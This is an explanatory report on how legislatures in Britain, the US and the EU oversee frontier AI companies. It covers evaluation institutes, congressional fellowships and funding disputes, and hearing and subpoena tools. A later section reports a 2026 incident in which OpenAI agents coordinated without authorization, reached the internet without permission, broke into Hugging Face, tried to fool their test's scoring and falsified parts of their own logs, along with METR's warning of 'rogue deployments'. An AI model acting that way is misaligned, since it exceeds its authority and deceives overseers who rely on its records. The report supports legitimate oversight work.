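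Two House bills from June 2026 would give a center a firmer legal basis. H.R. 9363, whose text the House Science Committee has posted, would give the Commerce Department 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee approved it along with nine other AI bills, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

The other bill, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would write CAISI into law and have it certify independent auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Large developers would have to hire one of these auditors and give it enough access to check both whether they follow their safety framework and whether the framework is adequate. The second check is unusual, and it is valuable because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. But the company would choose and presumably pay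 its auditor, and that arrangement has a mixed record in finance. The auditors would report to CAISI, so Congress would still depend on what the executive branch passed on.

The White House has meanwhile moved evaluation further out of public view. On June 2 President Trump ordered departments to develop a classified process for measuring AI's hacking abilities and a voluntary system for early government access to frontier models, a member said at the hearing Hendrix transcribed. In August the White House announced its framework for evaluating frontier AI but did not publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). There are sound reasons to classify a test of hacking ability, but it means a member of Congress cannot ask an executive in an open hearing whether the company's threshold is stricter than the government's.

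The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations of those models, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

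The Commission can evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a Europe-wide risk, but it has no right to test every model before launch. A scientific panel of independent experts, who may not work for AI developers, can prompt such an investigation by sending the AI Office a formal alert. Across the three systems, the panel comes closest to a public warning mechanism outside a minister's control, but its alerts go to the Commission, not the European Parliament.

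| | Britain's AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | A government department | A standards agency in the Commerce Department | The European Commission |
| Can it demand access to a model? | No | No | Yes, in certain circumstances |
| Can it stop a model's use? | No | No | The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw it |
| Duty to report to legislators | None in law; ministers give updates | None in a founding law | The Commission must report on how well the office works by August 2028 |

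Members of the European Parliament can question the Commission before 2028, and it has to reply. The scheduled report will also cover the office, including whether it has enough power, not any one company's model. So the body with the strongest powers over companies owes legislators little more detail about a particular safety claim than the other bodies do.

### Can an institute brief a committee in private?

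AISI can brief MPs in private if ministers agree. Select committees often meet in private, and Byrne's committee did so for 45 minutes before the public session of October 13, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's listing. The Osmotherly rules also allow departments to give committees sensitive information on the understanding that the committees won't publish it. In Washington, committees can close a session to discuss classified material, as House members and staff have done with the companies. The European Commission has a standing agreement with the European Parliament on sharing confidential documents.

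In Britain, secret intelligence normally goes to a different group of parliamentarians, the Intelligence and Security Committee, and the prime minister can have passages removed from its reports. The committee was designed to oversee the spy agencies, so it would not automatically oversee AISI's work. If ministers classified the institute's most important findings, Byrne's committee might have to rely on colleagues on the intelligence committee who could not tell it what they had read.

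A private briefing can still improve a public hearing. AISI's staff could tell members that a company's published test was too easy, or that the most revealing number is missing from its system card, without disclosing the number. Members would then know what to ask, and the company would have to answer on the record. Telling members the number would put them in a more awkward position, because they could hear a witness mislead the public and be unable to explain how they knew.

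AISI is probably constrained more by its need to keep the companies' trust. Much of what it knows about unreleased models comes from firms that shared it in confidence, and they may not be reassured by a promise of secrecy from a committee of eleven MPs. Parliamentary privilege protects members from lawsuits over what they say in the House, so a company would have little legal recourse if one of them revealed a trade secret there. If AISI holds any of the material that Anthropic has refused to show Byrne's committee and hands it over, the institute could lose early access to Anthropic's next model.

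## What do fellows, seconded experts and permanent staff add?

Even if the AI Security Institute briefed MPs in private, someone would have to turn the briefing into questions, and in most legislatures staff do that. In Congress, the majority and minority on each committee have their own staff, and every member has a personal office. Outside bodies pay for some of the experts who work in these offices, usually for a year or two, and critics have accused those experts of serving their funders.

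### What staff do before a hearing

Preparation for a hearing begins with the witness list. According to the Brennan Center, committee staff tend to invite people they already know, many of whom live in Washington, and lobbyists suggest witnesses who suit their clients. An aide who has worked in machine learning knows different people. If a company offers its vice president for policy, she can ask for the engineer who ran the tests, by name if the engineer has published a paper about them.

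Staff also write a briefing memo, and their technical training can change what the member learns from it. Suppose a system card reports that a model refused 98% of 1,000 dangerous requests. A generalist would probably copy this figure into the memo as good news, but someone who had run such tests would ask what the requests were. If 900 were crude and 100 came from skilled attackers, the model could have reached 98% by refusing every crude request and only 80 of the others, in which case one in five skilled attempts succeeded.

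The aide can now draft a question at step 4 of the five-step scale: "What was the refusal rate for the hardest requests?" The witness may reply that the company doesn't break the figure down, so the aide also writes a follow-up, "Will you send us the result for each request?" Few members would think of it with three minutes left. After the hearing, staff search the transcript for promises and unanswered questions and draft letters to the witness.

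Congress has missed such questions before. Between 2005 and 2011 it spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras that Boeing built along the border. In 2007, Boeing testified that the fence used "proven technology". The Brennan Center for Justice found that there were already signs of technical problems that year, but that apparently nobody raised them in oversight. The government canceled the program in 2011. An engineer on the staff would probably have asked where and how Boeing had proved the technology, though that might not have saved the money.

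Fellows do much of their work outside hearings. Shorr (2018), in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, interviewed ten technologists on congressional fellowships and seven of the senior aides who supervised them. Six of the ten fellows had staffed hearings, seven had drafted letters to agencies or companies, and only two had worked on bills. Supervisors especially valued having a fellow in private meetings with companies and lobbyists, where the fellow could tell them whether a technical claim made sense. One fellow noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to make legally required updates to its privacy protections.

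Technical staff can tell a member which claim looks weak, but the member may still not challenge it for political reasons. The people Shorr interviewed said that Democrats generally pressed companies harder and Republicans pressed agencies harder. One fellow warned that anyone who went further than their party usually does should expect pushback.

### How many people can do this work

In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center for Justice, 81% of senior congressional staff said access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise was "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with their access to it. By 2016, the House science committee's staff had shrunk by nearly 45%. This was part of a wider decline, in which congressional committees lost more than 1,000 positions in the three decades before 2023. Only about 2% of congressional staff have a doctorate.

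In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, Moore (2021) estimated that fewer than 20 of nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology. That is at most one for every 27 members. Travis Moore founded TechCongress, which supplies technologists to Congress, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But he had also experienced it as an aide in 2013, when he needed someone to explain what anonymizing data meant before his boss voted on a cybersecurity bill. He found nobody in Congress who could, so he asked a technology company's lobbyist.

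Most of these figures predate frontier AI as a political issue, and Congress has since added technical staff at GAO rather than on its committees. More recently, Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024, reported about 90 congressional openings for 36 fellows from the program that placed her (*What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, 2026). At that rate, about three in five openings would have gone unfilled.

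The Congressional Research Service used to post its own specialists temporarily to congressional committees, and by 2023 the House Appropriations Committee had explored reviving the practice. These secondments have no outside funder, so they avoid most of the arguments about fellowships.

### The main fellowship programs

Three programs place outside experts in Congress. TechCongress recruits technologists. The Horizon Institute for Public Service focuses on AI and biotechnology, and also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress for about 50 years, and more than 30 scientific societies sponsor fellows through it. In all three programs, the host office supervises the fellows and assigns their work.

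The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, by contrast, trains people who already work for Congress or the administration. It adds no one to an office, but what its students learn may stay there longer. Transformer reports that the foundation also co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Some of the teaching therefore comes from the industry.

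| Program | Who pays | How many people | For how long | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | Foundations, none giving more than 20% of its budget | 15 in 2026 | About ten months, or a year for senior fellows | Just under a third could stay in Congress, as of 2023 |
| Horizon | Foundations and individual donors | More than 100 current and former fellows, in and outside Congress | One to two years | All who had finished were still in policy or public service, in an early count |
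| AAAS | Scientific societies, foundations and the federal government | 36 in Congress | One year | No guaranteed job; Wagstaff went back to Oregon State University |
| Foundation for American Innovation | The students' own employers pay their salaries | Groups of mid-career staff | They keep their jobs throughout | They are already employed |

The Horizon total comes from Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a call for applications. The early count comes from Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a donor assessment written when Horizon had placed about 50 people. Staying in "policy or public service" can mean moving to a think tank, so it is weak evidence of staying in Congress.

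Fellows can start quickly. Wagstaff interviewed on August 15, 2023, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on August 30. But their postings are short. In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), Moore says two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay. About half of those don't get a permanent job. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in the same article that short postings don't address the underlying problem, because the expertise leaves with the person.

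A fellowship can end before a hearing that the fellow could have helped prepare. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists nine fellows in the 2026 class, out of 15, whose work explicitly includes AI. One of them joined the Democratic staff of the House Oversight Committee to work on federal technology, including AI. Early-career fellows like her were due to serve from January to October, according to TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. Unless the committee kept her on, she had left before its December 2 hearing on that year's AI incidents.

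Fellows may also miss the most useful briefings if they lack a security clearance. In 2021 Moore asked Congress to let offices sponsor clearances for fellows. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave House staff classified sessions on hacking, which a permanent aide with a clearance could attend but a fellow without one could not.

### The dispute over Horizon's money

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through Horizon, which Open Philanthropy had helped to create, and included nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

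Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed with Josh Hawley that advanced AI be licensed. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

Some critics saw a financial conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Some critics objected to the funder's beliefs. Open Philanthropy worried that future AI could threaten human survival, and Raji feared that this concern would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the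 arrangement looked like an attempt to hide where the fellows came from.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not pursue policy goals, choose fellows for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who want to influence specific policies (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). An Open Philanthropy spokesman described the 2017 grant as support for safety research, not an investment, and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow.

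The replies left some gaps. Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 also said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but added that the program valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview.

The accusation about profit is fairly weak. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners", so the licensing plan is hard to see as a favor to his company. The reporting showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that any of them changed a bill to suit a funder. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan.

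The accusation about beliefs is harder to dismiss, because a funder doesn't need to give instructions if a program attracts people who already agree with the funder. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. This split is good evidence against party bias, but people in both parties can hold the same view of AI risk.

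One critic, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, called the concern about catastrophe "speculative science fiction", a description that is harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into outside systems on their own. People can still reasonably disagree about how much of Congress's time such risks deserve compared with bias or privacy, and a fellow can influence how Congress divides that time just by choosing what to put in a memo.

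The dispute continues, partly because the money is hard to trace. In 2024 Horizon received $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings. Both organizations manage accounts for other donors, so it is hard to tell who originally gave the money. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reported similar accusations against Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, in September.

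### What the ethics rules cover

The House bans private supplements to members' office budgets, as the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) explains. Outside bodies can still pay fellows because the House treats fellowship programs as mid-career education, but House offices should not give a fellow duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor. Senate fellows may not work on issues related to the interests of the "individual company or industry" that funds them, and offices must avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

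How the Senate rule applies to Horizon is unclear, because a charitable foundation is neither a company nor an industry. The rule fits another case from 2023 much better. That year AAAS created a special group of six AI fellows, including Wagstaff, after Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, suggested it. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, roughly the cost of two fellows. All six went to Senate offices to work on AI.

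AAAS replied that the companies had no say in who the fellows were or where they went. This makes it harder for a company to plant an ally, but the Senate rule is about what fellows work on, not who picks them. Mundie argued that good policy requires talking to people who are "actually" doing the work, but senators can do that without letting those people's employers help pay Senate staff.

Enforcement depends largely on the senator who benefits from the fellow's help. Offices must report every quarter who pays a fellow and how much, but POGO found that about 16% of the reports filed between 1988 and 2016 lacked the source of the pay and about 17% lacked the amount. Fellows must disclose their own finances only if their salary is above a threshold, which was $132,552 in 2021 (Senate Ethics Committee, 2021). A senior TechCongress fellow receives $96,720, so the public might never find out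 if she still owned shares in a frontier company she used to work for.

In 2021, Moore proposed a public register of every outside-funded fellow, showing the original source of the money and any organization it passed through. He also wanted to bar fellows from lobbying their old office for a year, as Congress already did with its own staff. The register would address much of Skaggs's objection while letting every office keep its fellow.

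### Are employees on loan or permanent staff safer?

An AI company employee on loan to a committee has a more direct conflict of interest than a Horizon fellow, because she expects to return to the company and may depend on it for a promotion. She also knows things a fellow from a university doesn't, such as how the company really decides which tests to publish. But the House rule would keep her from working on anything that might benefit her employer, including most of the subjects a committee would want her help with.

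Permanent staff don't depend on a sponsor, but like the AI Security Institute's testers, they may hope for a job at an AI company. A ban on lobbying after they leave still lets them take other jobs at AI companies, and it doesn't remove the temptation to be lenient with the companies while on staff.

Congressional aides also hear from the industry on trips it funds. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia and other companies. Some of the aides worked for the leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force. The trip may have taught the aides something useful, but the companies they met were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws, a proposal the aides' bosses would have to consider.

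The risk also depends on the task. A member can judge a proposed question partly by reading it, and a request for test results is equally useful whether Microsoft or Moskovitz paid the person who wrote it. But a biased aide could leave a question out, and the member would not know it was missing. A clause in a bill is riskier, because a nonspecialist may not see how it would affect competitors. A second reader with a different funder, or none, would be an easy precaution.

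### Advisers in the British Parliament

British select committees can appoint specialist advisers, typically academics or retired practitioners. The committee pays them by the day to help with one inquiry or a series of inquiries. They suggest witnesses, comment on briefing papers, propose questions and read the draft report. An adviser works for the whole committee rather than one party's members, which suits a system where MPs agree in advance who will ask what.

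Committees ask advisers to declare relevant interests on appointment, then publish the declarations in their formal minutes. This is simpler and more open than the American arrangement, since anyone reading a committee's report can check who advised it. Declarations don't make independent people easier to find, since even a professor may depend on a company for research money or computing power, but MPs would know this before they relied on the advice.

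Parliament also runs academic fellowships through its technology office, POST. Researchers work there part-time on a project, usually paid by their university or a research funder. A fellow could write a good guide to judging AI tests, but a committee with a hearing in three weeks would do better with an adviser.

British ministers have wider access to seconded experts than MPs do. The technology department's fellowships bring people from industry into the public sector for a year, and the AI Security Institute has exemptions from normal civil service pay limits. Parliament can end up questioning a government that has hired most of the available experts.

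### Has a fellow changed a hearing or a law?

The clearest case is the Consumers LEARN AI Act. While advising Kelly, Wagstaff listed ideas for AI legislation, Kelly chose his priorities, and she helped develop one into the bill. It would have the Commerce Department plan and run a national campaign to teach people what AI can and can't do. Kelly and Rounds introduced it in July 2024, and Congress did not pass it. It returned in May 2025, combined with another AI education bill.

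So a fellow can get a bill introduced, but this one would not have required a frontier company to do anything. There is no evidence that the companies that helped to fund her group influenced the idea, and Wagstaff gives an ordinary reason for it, which is that lawyers and others were coming to harm by trusting false answers from chatbots.

The best example involving a hearing is an older one, in which a TechCongress fellow prepared a member for the 2018 hearings with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. The fellow told Shorr that Congress as a whole had questioned Zuckerberg poorly because it lacked technical staff, but that the fellow's own office was an exception. Shorr doesn't identify the fellow, so readers can't check whether the member's questions were any better. He also didn't set out to judge the fellows' performance, and TechCongress's founder worked with him on the evaluation.

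A study cited by the Brennan Center for Justice gives some indirect support. Bills that used research language were 2.2 times as likely as others to get out of committee and 82% more likely to become law. But members who are serious about passing a bill probably also take more trouble over the evidence, so the wording may not have caused the bills' success. Zelizer's experiments with state legislators are better evidence that a trusted staffer can change what members do, though the bills dealt with much simpler subjects than frontier AI.

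No published study appears to have compared the questions that members with and without technical staff ask AI companies. Much of the material for one already exists, since TechCongress publishes its placements and Congress publishes many hearing transcripts. A researcher could score each question on the five-step scale without knowing which members had a fellow. But offices that ask for a technologist probably care more about technology to begin with, which would bias the comparison. AAAS has about 90 openings for 36 fellows, so it could avoid this bias by assigning fellows by lottery among equally suitable offices, then comparing the members who got one with those who did not.

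## How can a committee check an answer after it is given?

When an executive gives a vague or surprising answer, the next member's five minutes often begin before anyone can follow up. Committee staff can return to the answer after the hearing, using tools that range from written questions to subpoenas. Legislators in Washington and London tried several of these tools after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

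### From written questions to perjury

The mildest tool in Congress is a question for the record, which a member sends to a witness after the hearing. The committee publishes the reply with the transcript. The company has time to look up a figure, so it can no longer decline to answer by saying it would have to check, but its lawyers also have time to edit the reply. No law sets a deadline. Members can send these questions only to a witness, and OpenAI avoided them in September by not sending one to the Senate hearing on the break-in.

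Any member of the majority or minority can write to a company, whether or not the company has testified. The company can ignore the letter. A false answer also carries less legal risk, because the federal law against false statements covers investigations that a committee has authorized and probably doesn't cover a letter from members acting on their own.

A demand for documents can produce better evidence than either. An email from the week of a release shows what people thought before they knew that Congress would ask. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025) records that in September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley followed a hearing on chatbots and children with letters demanding documents from several technology companies. Without a subpoena, though, companies don't have to comply with such a demand.

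A subpoena is a legal order to appear or hand over documents. Senate rules allow every committee and subcommittee to issue one, and each committee's own rules specify whose agreement the chair needs.

Lying to a congressional investigation can bring up to five years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the witness knew the statement was false. A true but misleading answer may be legal. In a bankruptcy case, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but didn't mention his own. In 1973 the Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because the lawyer should have noticed the gap and asked again. An executive who says that a model stayed below "our danger threshold", while thinking of the higher of two thresholds, is in much the same position as Bronston.

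### What SpaceX's absence showed about enforcement

The three kinds of legislature differ less in what they can order than in what they can do about a refusal.

| | US Senate committee | Commons select committee | New York City Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it can order to appear | Almost anyone in the United States | People in Britain, except MPs and peers | People and companies within reach of New York's courts |
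| What can follow a refusal | The full Senate votes to seek a prosecution or to sue | The House declares a contempt | A state court orders the witness to comply |
| Main weakness | Prosecutors may decline, and lawsuits are slow | The House last fined someone in 1666 and last jailed an outsider in 1880 | The subject has to concern the city |

SpaceX's AI division sent nobody to the New York hearing on October 5 despite a subpoena. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Finally Agrees To Testify* (2026) reported that SpaceX had agreed to testify by October 13, after facing the prospect of court enforcement.

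The initial penalty can't have worried SpaceX much. Under New York's rules of civil procedure, ignoring this kind of subpoena costs at most $50, plus any damages. But the council can then seek a court order without a federal prosecutor or a vote of the US Senate, and defying that order is contempt of court, which is far more serious. SpaceX may also have disliked the publicity. Either way, the company gained something by staying away, because it could study its competitors' answers before giving its own and did not have to sit beside them.

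The Senate is more powerful on paper, but Hawley only invited Sam Altman to his September hearing, so Altman was free to decline.

A Commons committee's power to demand evidence depends on whether the person or documents are in Britain. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly refused to appear before MPs who were investigating disinformation. When they learned that the founder of a small software company was visiting London with internal Facebook documents from a lawsuit, they ordered him to hand them over and published about 250 pages. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a committee has a better chance of obtaining its records than OpenAI's. The committee could not have ordered Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's witness in October, to attend, because he is a peer.

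### What OpenAI disclosed about Hugging Face

OpenAI first admitted on July 21 that its models were responsible for the break-in. Its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came out on August 26 and dated the start of the trouble two months earlier than the first account had.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves its first unauthorized message for other agents |
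| May 26 | An agent first reaches the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents overload an internal system |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the system, and the agents start communicating again |
| July 10 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents |
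| July 20 | OpenAI connects them to the attack |

OpenAI admitted that one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who dealt with the July 5 problem did not know how much this mattered. OpenAI therefore fixed the system and resumed its hacking tests. Outsiders could not have learned this from Hugging Face's records.

OpenAI also reported that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. It concluded that agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. A committee member might reasonably ask why the company kept running those tasks with reduced safeguards.

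### What METR added

On the same day, METR published its own findings. The investigators were two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and the company invited them back twice, for six days in all. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages the agents had sent.

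OpenAI named looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, but METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them so that they could fool it, and that stealing the answers mattered less. OpenAI also reported that many agents kept going after they already had a correct answer, which partly supports METR's view. The difference matters for regulation because better protection of answer keys would stop an agent that is after the answers, but might do little about one that is trying to fool the test.

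METR also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations were small, but a committee that obtains logs would still need someone to check their accuracy, because in this case the agents under investigation wrote some of the records themselves.

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and METR concentrated on the last seven days of it. OpenAI's timeline runs for 69 days, from May 12 to July 19, so METR looked closely at about a tenth of it. Those were the right days for understanding the attack on Hugging Face, but the scope excluded the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it.

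METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and called those agents "often-unreliable". Its report says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's president, Chris Painter, later told senators that the number was about 10,000, according to Liu. About 12% of the agents joined the message board if Painter's figure is right, and under 6% did if there were more than 20,000. The two numbers may describe different sets of runs, and a question for the record would settle whether they do.

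### What legislators asked, and what they got

On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing. On August 4, State Attorneys General (2026) asked the company to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data. The preservation request may be the most urgent step, because a later subpoena is no use if someone has already deleted the files.

Twenty-nine House Democrats signed the August 10 letter led by Representative Greg Casar (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Several of its 23 questions are at step 4 of the five-step scale. The members asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, who had done so and when, and whether the safeguards required by that classification were in place before the test. They also asked how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorized limits. Their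 last question was what OpenAI still did not know. Their request that the company publish its logs was at step 5.

OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. It referred the members to the published reports and a conference presentation, and did not provide the logs. On September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed questions that remained open, including the classification, the number of earlier incidents, and what happened to the data and passwords that the agents took. The complaint is largely fair, although the August report had already answered one of the most important questions, whether OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Casar set a new deadline of September 15 but, as a member of the minority, could not enforce it.

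Several more requests followed in early September:

| Date in 2026 | Who asked | What they wanted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 4 | Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee | The British government's assessment of the incident | September 18 |
| September 9 | Senator Richard Blumenthal | Answers to seven questions, including whether OpenAI restricted METR's investigation | September 24 |
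| September 10 | Senator Josh Hawley | Answers to 16 questions, and internal documents | October 1 |
| September 10 | Senator Chris Van Hollen | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies | Immediately |

Hawley, who announced his investigation as a subcommittee chair, asked for the most. He wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind OpenAI leaders' decisions. He accused the company of withholding important details and complained that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into how the attack came about and what followed (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

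Hawley's complaint is accurate about the scope, but METR described OpenAI as very forthcoming within it. Hawley held the hearing on September 30, one day before the documents in his own investigation were due, so senators could not count on having them when they questioned Painter.

Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to give the agencies enough information to assess its models' risks, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). This is a step-5 request, and the agencies have technical staff who could use the material. But these agencies are part of the executive branch, so senators would still have to rely on what the agencies chose to tell them, as MPs do with Britain's AI Security Institute.

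OpenAI answered both senators' announcements with a press statement that gave them no new information. The company called the incident an important moment for AI safety and said it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

Blumenthal (2026) made good use of evidence that did not come from OpenAI. Outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal asked how the company had failed to notice the posts, and whether it had refused any of METR's requests for information. Agents that act on the open internet leave traces there, so a committee may sometimes be able to check a company's story without the company's permission.

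Onwurah wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, instead of to OpenAI. That suits a committee whose main job is to examine the government, but it limited what she could learn. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Three days later, Narayan made a statement to MPs about the summer's incidents. Onwurah would have learned mostly about British policy even from a complete reply, because her questions were at steps 1 to 3.

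On August 24, 34 days after OpenAI's first admission, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further than any of them and announced a subpoena. According to Gizmodo (2026), it demanded all documents on the hack and the names of anyone who had raised concerns about the model's training beforehand, with a deadline of September 14. Those employees might be excellent witnesses, though they might be unhappy that their employer was compiling a list of them. Congress does not automatically receive what Alabama obtains, but a committee could ask for it.

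### What embedded evaluators can tell a committee

Before the Hugging Face attack, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report in the first half of 2026. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, summarizes these findings. A committee that had read them could have asked OpenAI about the danger before learning of the attack in July.

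Two companies have since made such access more regular. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's November arrangements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, cover METR and three other evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

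For a legislator, a limit on scope is worse than a redaction because it is harder to notice. Liam Byrne's committee could at least see from the blacked-out passages in METR's October report on Anthropic what to request. Readers of the August report would not have noticed that it covered only the permitted dates if METR had not said so. A delay matters most when it keeps a finding from members until after a hearing or a vote, so they should ask an evaluator whether it is holding anything back at a company's request.

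METR's August report opens with a statement that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Members can look for a similar statement in any evaluator's report and ask about it if it is missing.

METR's standard policy is to take no money from a company for this kind of assessment, but in August it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to run its analysis. The credits covered the cost of the work but not anyone's salary, so they are a smaller problem than a fee. The policy is METR's own, so members should ask the other three evaluators who pays them.

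Evaluators can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. METR wrote that it needs good relationships with the companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in the future. It acknowledged that this had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but stood by its conclusions. Legislators should probably rely on METR's numbers more than on its praise for OpenAI's openness.

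A committee could also subpoena an evaluator. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The committee could get the rest from METR without OpenAI's cooperation, but the next company with an embarrassing incident might then not bring in METR, so it would make more sense to subpoena the company first.

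The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should also establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior and whether the planned fixes would work. That could take weeks or months, too long for most committees to wait before a hearing, so METR also suggests narrower early reports on the basic facts.

### What the law puts on the table

Under disclosure laws, a committee does not have to ask for some of this information. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Companies have lobbied Congress to override state AI laws, so the California and New York laws may not last in their present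 form.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework | A summary of the content used for training |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
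| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| What legislators receive | An anonymized annual summary from 2027 | Annual reports from that office | No incident reports by right |

In all three systems, others read the reports before legislators do. California's emergency office may forward an incident report to the state legislature, but it has to weigh trade secrets and security first. The yearly summary will show how many incidents there were, but it may not name the companies.

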